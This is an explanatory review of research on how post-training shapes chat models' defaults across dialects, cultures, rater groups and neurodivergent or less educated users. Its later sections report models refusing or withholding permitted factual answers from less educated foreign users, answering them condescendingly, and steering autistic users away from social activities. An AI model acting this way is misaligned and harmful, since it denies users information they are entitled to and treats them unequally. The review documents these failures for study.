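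British spelling may have an advantage over African American English, but it is still a minority form in the data. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as "color" and "colour", and counted them in 21 public post-training datasets. American forms made up 76% of about 29 million occurrences, ranging from 65% to 90% across the datasets. In data for preferences, reward models and safety, they made up 81%.

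Pretraining data also favours American spellings, which had an average share of between 73% and 87% in six pretraining collections. Post-training thus continues an existing imbalance and may strengthen it. Nayeem and Rafiei tested the base and post-trained versions of five model families on pairs of sentences that differed only in a regional form and had the same number of tokens. All 10 models assigned a lower probability to the British version, and in every family the difference was larger after post-training.

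Asking a model for British English only partly reduces its use of American English. Nayeem and Rafiei classified 50-word answers by whether their phrases were more typical of American or British books. When the prompt requested British English, the share of GPT-4o's answers to encyclopedic questions that counted as American fell from 79% to 45%. For StableLM-2, a small model from a British developer, the share fell only from 74% to 70%. The classifier had to label every answer either American or British, so some of the remaining "American" answers may have contained nothing that a British reader would notice.

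### Teaching a model to match its user

Kou and colleagues tried to make OLMo-2-1B match users who write in African American English or Singlish by adding preference pairs in which the dialect reply was preferred. Adding up to 20,000 pairs had no detectable effect on dialect features that the pairs didn't contain. With 60,000 pairs, a third of the training data, the model began to match users more, but it also put dialect features into replies to people who had written in Standard English. Across four training runs, its Singlish replies contained between 1 and 9 times as many of the trained features as the user's own message, and its replies in African American English contained fewer than half as many.

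Training on the pairs makes the model use too much dialect. In every pair, the dialect reply is marked as better than the standard one, so the model learns that more dialect is always better. No pair shows it when a reply has too much dialect, or that a Standard English speaker should get a standard reply.

Kou and colleagues' remedy, calibrated accommodation pairs, adds both lessons.

| User writes in | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Share of the pairs |
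|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | Dialect features at close to the user's own rate | Standard English | Half |
| Dialect | Dialect features at close to the user's own rate | Dialect features in every sentence | A quarter |
| Standard English | Standard English | Dialect features in every sentence | A quarter |

They trained OLMo-2-1B on these pairs and compared it with a model trained on the one-sided pairs and with a control that got only standard replies.

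| Measure | Control | One-sided pairs | Calibrated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence ratio on features absent from training | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.176 |
| Singlish in replies, relative to the user's rate | 0 | 2.59 | 0.79 |
| African American English in replies, relative to the user's rate | 0 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Dialect features per 100 words for Standard English users | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Dialect features per 100 words when the user asked for Standard English | 0 | 0.96 | 0.68 |

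The calibrated pairs stopped the model from imposing dialect on Standard English speakers and from exaggerating Singlish, without reducing its ability to follow instructions. They also raised convergence more than the one-sided pairs did, but the one-sided pairs came from an older program with a formatting fault. When the researchers rebuilt the one-sided pairs with the newer program, those pairs raised convergence about as much as the calibrated ones, though the model's Singlish replies then contained dialect features at more than 10 times the user's rate.

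The method isn't ready for general use. It met only two of the five criteria the researchers set in advance. The model still used too little African American English, and it sometimes used dialect after the user had explicitly asked for Standard English, a new steerability failure. On the larger Qwen3-8B, calibrated pairs raised convergence by only 0.017, just short of the researchers' minimum of 0.02, while one-sided pairs raised it by 0.154.

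Counting dialect features is also a poor way to tell whether a reply sounds right. Painter and colleagues trained models to write Australian, Indian and Northern British English, using reinforcement learning to reward replies with more features from a linguistic atlas. Judges found text from the reinforcement-learning method with the highest feature scores no more dialectal than text from SFT alone, and the least dialectal in a direct comparison with DPO and another form of reinforcement learning. The atlas lists features that occur somewhere in a variety, and packing many of them into one reply doesn't make it sound like a person from that place. The small differences between methods are uncertain because there were only two human judges per variety. SFT on dialect data had a clearer effect. Judges found its output more dialectal than an ordinary chat model's in 84% of decided comparisons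 for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English.

Even the rate at which a user uses dialect features may be the wrong target for a model. Oh and colleagues asked linguists which grammatical features a model should use in its replies, rather than just understand in a user's message. The linguists rejected up to 90% of the features in the atlas, depending on the variety. For example, they all agreed that people often use "like" as a filler and that a model should not. Native speakers of six varieties then compared two versions of a model's reply, and preferred the one limited to approved features in 81% of cases and the one written as a user might write in 4%. A model can therefore have a low convergence ratio because it rightly avoids some features, so the ratio isn't a direct measure of harm.

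### When a model rewrites the user's own words

When a model edits a user's email, it changes what goes out under the user's name, whereas a reply in another language variety leaves the user free to write as they like. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found, across more than 880,000 texts in seven datasets, that models that polished or rewrote texts kept the main content but made the writing more alike. Variance in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the dataset and model. Readers who use style to learn about a writer, for instance in hiring or medical diagnosis, would have less information.

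Experiments show that AI suggestions can also change people's writing style. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about cultural topics with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing toward Western styles and saved the American participants more effort. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) reports a similar effect among Japanese and American participants. The drafts changed participants' style most when the drafts' cultural style differed from the participants' own.

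In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) give the most detailed count of what disappears when models rewrite text, a loss they call "cultural ghosting". In one example, a model changes "Kindly do the needful", the opening of an Indian office email, to "Please complete the task". This keeps the instruction but loses a deferential tone and a common Indian English idiom. The researchers searched emails, social media posts and news articles for 108 such markers of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English, then had five open models rewrite each text.

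When the prompt asked for a more professional and grammatical text, the models removed 53% of the markers. They removed 72% of the markers that express politeness or social relations, such as "Respected Sir", 56% of grammatical markers and 37% of vocabulary markers. Navneet and colleagues' headline figure is only 10% because it is an average per text across all their prompts. The collection had fewer than one marker for every two texts, so texts with nothing to remove probably lowered that average.

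The user asked for some of these changes. A person who wants a more professional email may be glad to lose "discuss about", and Navneet and colleagues did not ask speakers of these varieties which changes they minded. Neither their study nor the experiments with writers tested base models, so this research documents what AI writing tools do but not how much of it fine-tuning caused.

Asking the models to preserve the writer's cultural voice and regional expressions reduced the average loss per text by 29%. It also led models to keep a word like "kindly" but rewrite the sentence around it so that it no longer conveyed respect for a superior. In one model, Mistral-7B, the share of such cases rose from 8% to 23%. Requiring models to copy the marked phrases exactly reduced the loss more, by 47% in a trial on 200 texts.

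## Does fine-tuning favour the values of some cultures and groups?

Fine-tuning can favour some cultures' values, but the measured effect is modest. Ryan and colleagues compared chat models with their base models and found that post-training moved survey answers toward American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria, but not clearly relative to opinion in Germany, Brazil or Australia. Many other researchers find that chat models express values more common in Western countries, but they usually test only finished models, so they can't tell how much of this came from fine-tuning.

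### Survey answers before and after post-training

Ryan and colleagues used GlobalOpinionsQA, a collection of 2,556 questions from international surveys on subjects such as politics, religion and technology. It records the share of people in each surveyed country who gave each answer. Pollsters had asked most of the questions in only a few countries, so the researchers picked seven countries from different parts of the world and kept the 245 questions answered in all seven.

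For each question, they compared a country's shares, $Q$, with the probabilities that a model gave the same answers, $P$. Their measure of similarity was one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) - \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

$M$ is the average of the two distributions, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the same divergence that RLHF uses as a penalty. With logarithms to base 2, similarity is 1 when the distributions match and 0 when they have no answers in common. A model that answers "yes" 80% of the time has a similarity of about 0.93 to a country that splits evenly and about 0.72 to one where 20% say "yes".

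The table shows how much more similar Llama 2's answers were to American opinion than to opinion in three other countries. A negative number means the answers were closer to opinion in the other country.

| Country compared with the US | Llama 2 base model | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 points | 4.5 points |
| China | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Nigeria | −2.5 points | 3.5 points |

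The other models showed similar trends. All of them agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans before post-training, and more with Americans afterwards.

These are differences between two similarities, so they don't show whether a model moved toward the US or away from the other country. Many chat models are also overconfident, which may explain part of the change, because a model that becomes more confident can move closer to one country than another while still favouring the same answer.

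### Whose ratings does a model learn from?

If raters from different groups judge the same answers differently, a model may learn the values of whichever group the developers recruit. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested this with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five chatbot answers to prompts about gender and rated each one on toxicity, stereotypical bias, sensitivity, emotional awareness and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a model without safety filters, so some were offensive.

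Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, so if a woman had a 50% chance of doing so, a man would have about a 45% chance. For emotional awareness, conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities. This is little evidence about countries whose cultures are further apart, but it shows that recruiting from two countries does not necessarily capture the main disagreements within either.

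Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven models on each group's ratings separately. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between white and Black raters' models was about the same. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's.

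The choice of raters therefore changed the models, but these scores can't show which models were better. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned the scores, and its ratings of emotional awareness may be closer to those of white or liberal raters. Conservative and Black participants had rated the same answers as more emotionally aware, so they might also have scored the resulting models differently.

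People within each group often disagreed too, and raters differed on how to score about 85% of the answers. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling this disagreement when training a model to be less toxic.

| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One person's rating | 0.146 |
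| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. But averaging worked almost as well, even though it gives each answer a single label, as majority voting does. The advantage over majority voting may come from counting a single very negative rating that a majority vote would discard. Requiring full agreement probably did poorly in part because it left so little data. These results do not show that a model trained on every rating serves dissenting raters better, because the outcome was one toxicity score for everybody.

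For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited a wider range of raters. The 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, discussed subjects of their own choosing with 21 chat models and scored the replies. A model's popularity varied by region. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. These rankings are uncertain, since the researchers found that results from samples of 100 people were very noisy.

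Kirk and colleagues also simulated panels that each chose one model for everyone. In the US sample, panels of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by representative panels of the same size. Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 white people appeared to choose models that gave slightly higher average satisfaction across the population, but lower satisfaction among people who weren't white.

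No panel could have chosen one model that satisfied everyone. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of getting an American participant's top score when it appeared alongside three others. The participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated, so the full range of preferences is probably wider.

### When the candidate answers are too alike

Raters can't express their differences if all the answers they see are similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want secular comfort. If all four candidate replies are secular, a religious rater still has to pick one, and the data won't show that the rater wanted something else.

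Zhang and colleagues measured values along two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religious belief, to secular-rational values. The second runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy. Researchers often plot countries on these two dimensions in a "cultural map".

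The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests, including a balanced answer and one from each end of a dimension of values. In every country, preferences centred near the balanced answer but varied widely, and a substantial number of people favoured each combination of values. Adapting a model to a national average would therefore still leave many people in that country with answers they don't prefer.

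The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 chat models. Almost all the answers in English were on the secular-rational and self-expression side, a range that covered only 41% of people's preference scores. This leaning was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers. When a model independently generated four answers to a request, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time.

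To test how this affects training, Zhang and colleagues took prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o choose the answer that best fitted a particular value. They used these choices to adapt two Llama models, either by putting examples in the prompt or by fine-tuning. When the answers to choose from were generated independently, the fine-tuned models beat the originals at expressing the target value only about half the time, close to chance. Drawing the answers from 21 different models didn't solve the problem.

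Asking one model to write four answers together "that represent diverse values" brought out traditional and survival-oriented answers, even though the prompt didn't name those values. The models could therefore produce these missing perspectives but left them out by default. Zhang and colleagues call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. With this method, fine-tuned models beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time.

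Narrow defaults can therefore sustain themselves, because a developer who generates candidate answers with an already fine-tuned model gives the next raters little chance to reward anything different. The researchers used their method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so the data show how people's preferences differ on the same prompt.

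### How reliable is a model's place on the cultural map?

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave 12 models the ten survey questions that earlier researchers had used to place models on the cultural map. The ten models that gave enough answers to be placed, including four developed in China, all fell in the self-expression half. This agrees with earlier findings that models cluster near Western countries. But on the map's other dimension, the models ranged from fairly traditional to strongly secular, so "Western" describes them only loosely.

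A single model's position was much less certain. Nguyen and Ahmad repeated each question with ten random seeds, which change the model's random choices, and with 30 versions of the instructions. They then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

To calculate the ratio, the researchers added the spread in a model's answers across seeds to the spread across instructions, then divided the sum by the spread between the average answers of different models. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question that they could score, meaning that a model's own answers varied more than the models differed from one another.

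Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, a distance comparable to the gap between some countries. One prompt is therefore not enough to justify saying that a model resembles a particular country. This criticism applies less to the general leaning toward self-expression, because the ratio compares noise with differences between models, and the leaning is something the models share.

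Nguyen and Ahmad also distinguish reliability from validity. A model may give the same answer every time without that answer reflecting anything like a culture. A person's answer to a question about God usually reflects their upbringing and how they live, whereas a model's may reflect only how it handles that kind of question, and may not predict what it would say to a grieving user.

Post-training can also make this kind of measurement impossible. Llama-3.1-8B refused to say whether homosexuality or abortion is justifiable under any version of the instructions. Nguyen and Ahmad attribute such refusals to safety training and point out that they affect the questions that best distinguish cultures.

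Refusals also complicated the test of AceGPT-7B, a model post-trained on Arabic text. If training text determines a model's values, AceGPT should have been close to Arab countries. It refused the question about national pride, so the researchers couldn't place it. When they filled in a neutral answer as a rough check, the closest countries were in East Asia and Eastern Europe. They regard this as evidence that training text doesn't simply determine a model's values. The evidence is weak because they asked every question in English and didn't test the model AceGPT was built from. Arabic training might have moved AceGPT closer to Arab opinion than the original model was, or changed only its answers in Arabic.

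### Asking for a decision instead of an opinion

In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) tried to avoid refusals by turning survey questions into practical dilemmas. For example, they replaced a question about how important religion is with one about whether the model would support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. They compared the probabilities of answers A and B, so the model didn't have to write a reply that might be evasive.

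All three small chat models that Dang and colleagues tested leaned further toward secular-rational and self-expression values in these dilemmas than in direct survey questions, so the leaning isn't just a result of refusals. But as with the CDEval questions, a forced choice can exaggerate a weak preference. They also asked 65 people in Vietnam both kinds of question, and the two sets of answers were clearly related for only six of the ten values.

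They then tried to change the models' values by activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. To find the pattern for a dimension, they compared the activity produced by choices at its opposite ends. Steering a model along one dimension also moved it along the other, by 0.72 to 0.81 units for every unit of intended movement. A push toward secular values, for example, also changed a model's position on self-expression. Adding a detailed description of a person from the target country reduced this side effect, most in Llama, where it fell from 0.72 to 0.53.

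The two dimensions are also correlated among countries, with a coefficient of 0.474, so Dang and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce a real social pattern. But an individual may not fit that pattern. A devout person who strongly values self-expression needs a model that can express traditional religious values without also giving more weight to security and conformity. A method that shifts both dimensions together would serve that person badly, even if it brought the model closer to their country's average.

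### A score of over 99%

*MVPBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that makes these difficulties look easy to solve. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 models on the preferences of PRISM's 1,500 participants, using DPO and a method that trains only a small number of added weights. The 7B model's score rose from 44.08% to 99.60%.

Liang and colleagues had GPT-4o write questions for each participant, with one answer that matched the person's stated preferences and one that went against them. The score is the share of questions on which the model favoured the matching answer more strongly than a reference model did. DPO trains a model to do almost exactly this, so the score shows that the training worked on new questions of the same kind. That is a much narrower result than showing that the model adapts to people from 75 countries.

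The model did much worse when it wrote its own answers. Only 26.6% of its answers closely resembled the fitting answer, up from 5.9% before training, and the best of the four models reached 31.1%. On a separate preference test, the 7B model's score rose only from 50.5% to 54.9%.

The "values" in this benchmark are also mostly qualities of writing or service, such as fluency, factuality, creativity and safety. Most PRISM participants wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers, so a model could learn to favour such answers without relying much on the individual's profile. Swapping the user profiles would test this, since a model that adapts to individuals should change its choices. A model that passed this test could still favour one culture's values by default.

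### Bias from pretraining and bias from fine-tuning

The survey comparison by Ryan and colleagues is the clearest evidence here that post-training added a bias, because Llama 2's base model was about as close to Jordanian opinion as to American opinion. In another of their experiments, the bias came from pretraining, and preference fine-tuning hardly changed it.

That experiment tested a reward model used to train a chat model called Starling. The researchers collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. On average, it ranked the US above 99.4% of the others. Its rankings also correlated closely with Americans' opinions of other countries in Gallup polls (0.93 for 2017 and 0.85 for 2023).

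Starling itself did not acquire these preferences. Its ranking of countries had little in common with the reward model's and closely resembled those of other models built on the same base model, Mistral. The rankings of models built on Llama 2 also resembled one another. Ryan and colleagues suggest that such questions rarely came up during preference fine-tuning, so the reward model could not change how Starling answered them.

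A biased reward model is therefore not proof of a biased chat model. But a bias may extend beyond the topics used in training. In Dierking and colleagues' experiments, one-sided training also changed answers on topics absent from the data.

The source of a bias affects which remedy is likely to work. More varied raters could help if the bias comes from whose preferences the developers collected. They would help much less if the model rarely generates the answers those raters want, and the developers would then need more varied candidate answers too. To find the source, researchers could ask a base model and each later version the same questions, using several wordings and the languages of the countries they compare.

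## How well do standard defaults fit neurodivergent people and others with atypical needs?

Standard defaults fit some neurodivergent people badly and others well. Telling a model about one's needs changes its answers but doesn't reliably improve them. Neurodivergent people are those whose attention, perception or thinking differs from the majority's, as in autism, dyslexia or ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder). Hardly any research on these users compares a model before and after fine-tuning, so most of the evidence shows how finished chat models behave, not which part of training caused that behaviour.

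### One request, two good answers

A user might write, "I have a report that was due last week and I can't make myself start. Help." A standard reply might begin with reassurance that this happens to everybody, then give eight tips, such as splitting the report into parts, silencing the phone and setting a timer. A person with ADHD may know all eight already. If they have trouble getting started, choosing among the tips gives them another task to start. A better reply for that person might be two sentences asking them to open the document and type a title, then come back for the next step.

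Preference data can easily favour the longer reply. If 5% of raters have ADHD and 90% of them prefer the short reply, while 70% of the other raters prefer the long one because it looks more complete, the long reply wins 67% of comparisons. At a beta of 10, which gives the KL penalty a weight of only 0.1, and with a starting model that gives both replies equally often, the optimal policy gives the long reply about 1,200 times as often as the short one. The raters also don't have an overdue report of their own to finish, so even those with ADHD may judge the advice by how sensible it looks.

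Users describe this need. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, analysed 3,984 social media posts about ChatGPT and autism. One autistic user with "task paralysis" had listed everything that needed doing and asked ChatGPT to put it in order. There is less evidence from people with ADHD. *Extending LLM-based support for software engineers with ADHD* (2026) assesses a tool partly on how well it helps engineers begin a task they are avoiding, but only one engineer with ADHD tried it in their own work, for about two weeks. This evidence doesn't show that the two-sentence reply suits everyone with the diagnosis.

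### One way of giving advice

The standard reply's opening reassurance is also a default. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) sorted replies by whether they comfort or challenge the person, and by whether they support a realistic view of the situation and an informed decision. They call the five resulting types "personas", a term that refers to the adviser's approach, not the user's identity. The examples in the table, based on the overdue report, are invented.

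| Persona | Approach | What it might tell the person with the overdue report |
|---|---|---|
| Healer | Comforting and constructive | This is hard, and you can still choose what to do next |
| Enabler | Comforting but not constructive | Don't worry about it, deadlines are unfair |
| Stoic | Challenging and constructive | You are avoiding this, so tell your manager today |
| Doomer | Challenging but not constructive | You always do this and it won't change |
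| Technician | Practical | Write the headings first, then the results |

Human replies to 1,280 situations posted on Reddit varied with the situation, while three frontier models mostly stuck to one reassuring approach. Kumar and colleagues call this persona collapse. The human replies weren't necessarily better advice, since Reddit users sometimes upvote cruelty or wit.

The models may encode which approach a post calls for, even when their replies don't use it. The researchers trained a probe on the internal activity of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct after it had read a post but before it began to reply. The probe picked the approach used in the human reply 65% of the time, while the model's own reply used that approach only 31% of the time. When the human reply was a constructive challenge, the probe identified this in 75% of cases, but the model challenged the person in only 5%. However, a probe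 that used only the model's initial representations of the words reached 60% overall, so much of this information may come from the post's wording rather than the model's later processing.

Kumar and colleagues compared 13 ways of training the model to vary its approach. Training it to imitate the human replies directly produced more variety, but comforting replies often became indulgent and challenging ones cynical. In a blinded study, 178 people with experience of giving advice rated these replies below the original model's. For the best method, the researchers fine-tuned the model on model-written replies that matched the approach of a human reply, then used reinforcement learning to reward quality. The share of replies with the matching approach rose from 31% to 45%. When a probe indicated that the person posting needed some pushback, the model gave it 61% of the time, up from 19%.

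A second study, with 159 raters, found almost no difference in immediate preference between the repaired model and the original. When raters were asked which reply would help more in the longer term, the repaired model had a 56% chance of ranking higher. Preference fine-tuning usually relies on immediate preferences, which would probably have missed this improvement. But the raters also thought the repaired model's replies were somewhat more likely to do harm, although the model judges had predicted less harm. The raters were assessing advice to strangers, and nobody followed up with the people who had asked for it.

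### Telling the model about a neurotype

Users can tell a model what they need when its default doesn't suit them. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (Gupta and Buryi, 2026) tested how models respond to this kind of information, using a benchmark called NDBench. The study invented four users, one with ADHD, one autistic, one with dyslexia, and one with both autism and ADHD. For each user, it sent 24 requests to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three versions: with no information about the user, with a profile, and with a profile plus four instructions on how to adapt. This produced 576 responses.

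| Change from responses with no profile | Profile only | Profile and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Length, in tokens | +39 | +84 |
| Headings per response | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| Words per numbered step | +6 | +13 |
| Hedging words, such as "maybe" | From about 2 to under 0.5 | From about 2 to under 0.5 |
| Emojis | From almost none to about 1 | From almost none to about 1 |

Gupta and Buryi count the first three rows as structural changes and the last two as superficial ones. The tone also became less cheerful, and the share of lines in bulleted lists hardly changed. Gupta and Buryi conclude that the models reorganised their answers rather than only changing the tone. The layout did change, but the instructions explicitly asked for headings and every profile stated a preferred format, so the extra headings mainly show that the models can follow formatting requests. It is also unclear whether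 the changes help. With full instructions, the steps became about twice as long, and a person who is stuck on an overdue report may want shorter ones. No neurodivergent people rated the responses. Because the profiles included preferences about format, detail and tone, NDBench can't show what happens when a user writes only "I have ADHD".

The researchers also looked for advice that encourages masking, which means suppressing autistic or other neurodivergent traits in order to fit in. Psychologists have linked masking to distress. Two language models scored each response from 0 (no such advice) to 4. A profile alone made almost no difference: Claude's average went from 0.56 to 0.58 and GPT's from 0.78 to 0.76. The averages fell, to 0.31 and 0.50, only when the prompt told the models not to advise users to "seem normal". So the models still encouraged conformity after learning that the user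 was neurodivergent, and stopped doing so as often when told to. (The scores are low partly because only a quarter of the requests were designed to invite such advice.)

In one of those requests, a user whose boss kept telling them to "read the room" asked how to force themselves to act more normal. Without a profile, both models gave practical tips for meetings. With the instructions, both first rejected the goal, then offered a way to work out what the boss meant. Gupta and Buryi count the second approach as less harmful, following research on masking, but the user had asked for help to fit in and might have had good reasons. The two judges couldn't agree on whether responses were infantilising, stereotyped or pathologising, so NDBench gives no usable evidence about those faults.

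### Cautious advice for autistic users

What users disclose about themselves can also change what a model recommends. For *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose between two options, such as joining colleagues for drinks or going home to rest, and collected 345,000 answers. Some prompts included a statement such as "I am autistic".

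When users disclosed that they were autistic, all six models became more likely to advise turning down invitations, about 2.4 times as likely on average. The change was largest in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which advised declining invitations 16% of the time without the disclosure and 74% with it. Most models also steered autistic users away from dates, confrontations and new experiences. Disclosure significantly changed the advice in half of the 72 combinations of six models and 12 stereotypes.

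Wohn and colleagues tested whether stereotypes explained these changes by comparing the effect of disclosing autism with the effect of claiming the stereotypical trait directly, for example "I have poor social skills". The two effects were correlated for some traits, but the average correlation was weak, between 0.01 and 0.33 depending on the model, so the models weren't simply treating "autistic" as a synonym for the stereotypes.

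Whether the caution is a fault depends on the user. Wohn and colleagues showed examples to 11 autistic adults. One appreciated advice that wouldn't push them into burnout. Another was furious that a model had discouraged someone from asking out a person they liked, and a third objected, "It's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Some participants welcomed the caution in one situation and resented it in another. Ignoring the disclosure would be no better, since people who mention their autism presumably expect it to affect the advice. But they lack a way to tell the model how the advice should change.

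### Writing in an autistic voice

Some users want a model to write for them, which requires it to approximate their own voice. *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, by Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026), tests whether models distort text when they write as an autistic person. Ten models rewrote Reddit sentences twice, once as an autistic person addressing autistic people and once as a neurotypical (not neurodivergent) person addressing neurotypical people. Comparing the two versions separates the persona's effect from the changes that any rewriting makes.

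The neurotypical and autistic versions differed little. Over 13,274 usable pairs, the neurotypical versions kept slightly more of the original wording, by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, and both preserved the meaning about equally well. Both made the sentences more positive, by about 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the autistic versions added only 0.01 to that. The general shift toward positivity, which could remove frustration or dark humour that an autistic person wants to keep, is about 30 times as large as the extra shift from the autistic persona.

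Some models failed in stranger ways. Mistral NeMo returned a label with no text after it for the autistic version, but paraphrased normally for the neurotypical one. Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 described the task instead of doing it. Rizvi and colleagues blame alignment training, because the failures seemed to correlate with the type of training rather than model size. But they identified each failure in only one or two models and didn't compare any model with its base version. The prompt also told the models to save their work in a spreadsheet, which may have caused some of the odd output.

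Researchers also cannot easily fill the gap by having models play neurodivergent users. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) compared groups of people's disagreements on political opinions, moral questions and the appeal of websites with the disagreements between models playing those groups. The two were weakly or even negatively correlated.

### Less accurate answers for less educated users

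A description of the user can make a model's factual answers less accurate. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions. In one test, the biographies were nearly identical except for the user's education and country. The table shows the percentage of school science questions that each model answered correctly.

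| User described in the prompt | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, highly educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Claude did far worse for the less educated Iranian than for anyone else, though neither trait alone had much effect. GPT-4 barely changed, so chat models don't necessarily have this problem. Llama did worse whenever the prompt included a biography, and worse for the highly educated American than for the less educated one, so we can't infer much about the effect of education from its results. In other tests, on questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for users described as less educated or as non-native speakers of English.

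Claude also declined 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when the prompt had no biography. It told one such user that the terminology seemed outside their life experience, and it withheld facts about ovulation and nuclear power that it gave to others. The researchers read through the refusals and judged 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users to be condescending or mocking. In some answers, Claude imitated broken English without being asked to.

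Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that RLHF may teach models to withhold answers from people they might mislead. This is plausible, but they tested no base models. Some of their user biographies were also caricatures (one user from Texas "didn't get much schoolin'"), and they acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the results. The models they tested are now more than two years old.

No newer study repeats the experiment exactly. The closest is *Lost in Translation* by Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), who varied the fluency of the request instead of a description of the person. They had a model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of proficiency, then gave 5,000 of the results to 34 open models. Each one-point improvement in an aspect of the request's fluency, on a four-point scale, raised the quality of the response by 0.04 to 0.14 points out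 of five, compared with about 0.21 for using a model ten times larger. Requests with a limited vocabulary or weak organisation tended to get responses with the same weakness, which is a problem for people who use a model because their English is limited. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes, however.

Part of this gap may be unavoidable. How fully a request developed its ideas was one of the strongest influences on response quality, and a vaguer request gives any assistant less information. Better grammar made little difference, and among requests with similar meanings it was associated with slightly worse responses.

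### Workarounds, and what they cost

Neurodivergent users have found many ways to work around the defaults. Gupta and Buryi note in their review of earlier research that some write lengthy standing instructions describing their neurotype and the format they want. Wohn and colleagues' interviewees suggested describing particular traits instead of giving a diagnosis, or asking the same question with and without disclosing the diagnosis and comparing the answers. One said they might disclose it in a temporary chat, to keep control over how it affected later replies. Another wouldn't disclose autism at all, and preferred to ask follow-up questions until the answer was useful.

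Other autistic users like the standard style. In an earlier study by Jang and colleagues, which Wohn and colleagues summarise, autistic workers preferred a chatbot's advice about communication at work to a person's, partly for its structure and earnest tone, though professionals who reviewed the advice worried that it assumed a neurotypical perspective. In posts that Ma and colleagues collected, one user called ChatGPT "the first place that thinks in a way we do". Others used it to soften blunt emails, and one came to depend on it so heavily that they described the result as "the ultimate masking". A single "autistic mode" would therefore suit some autistic people worse than the present default, but interviews with 11 people or posts by self-selected users can't show how many.

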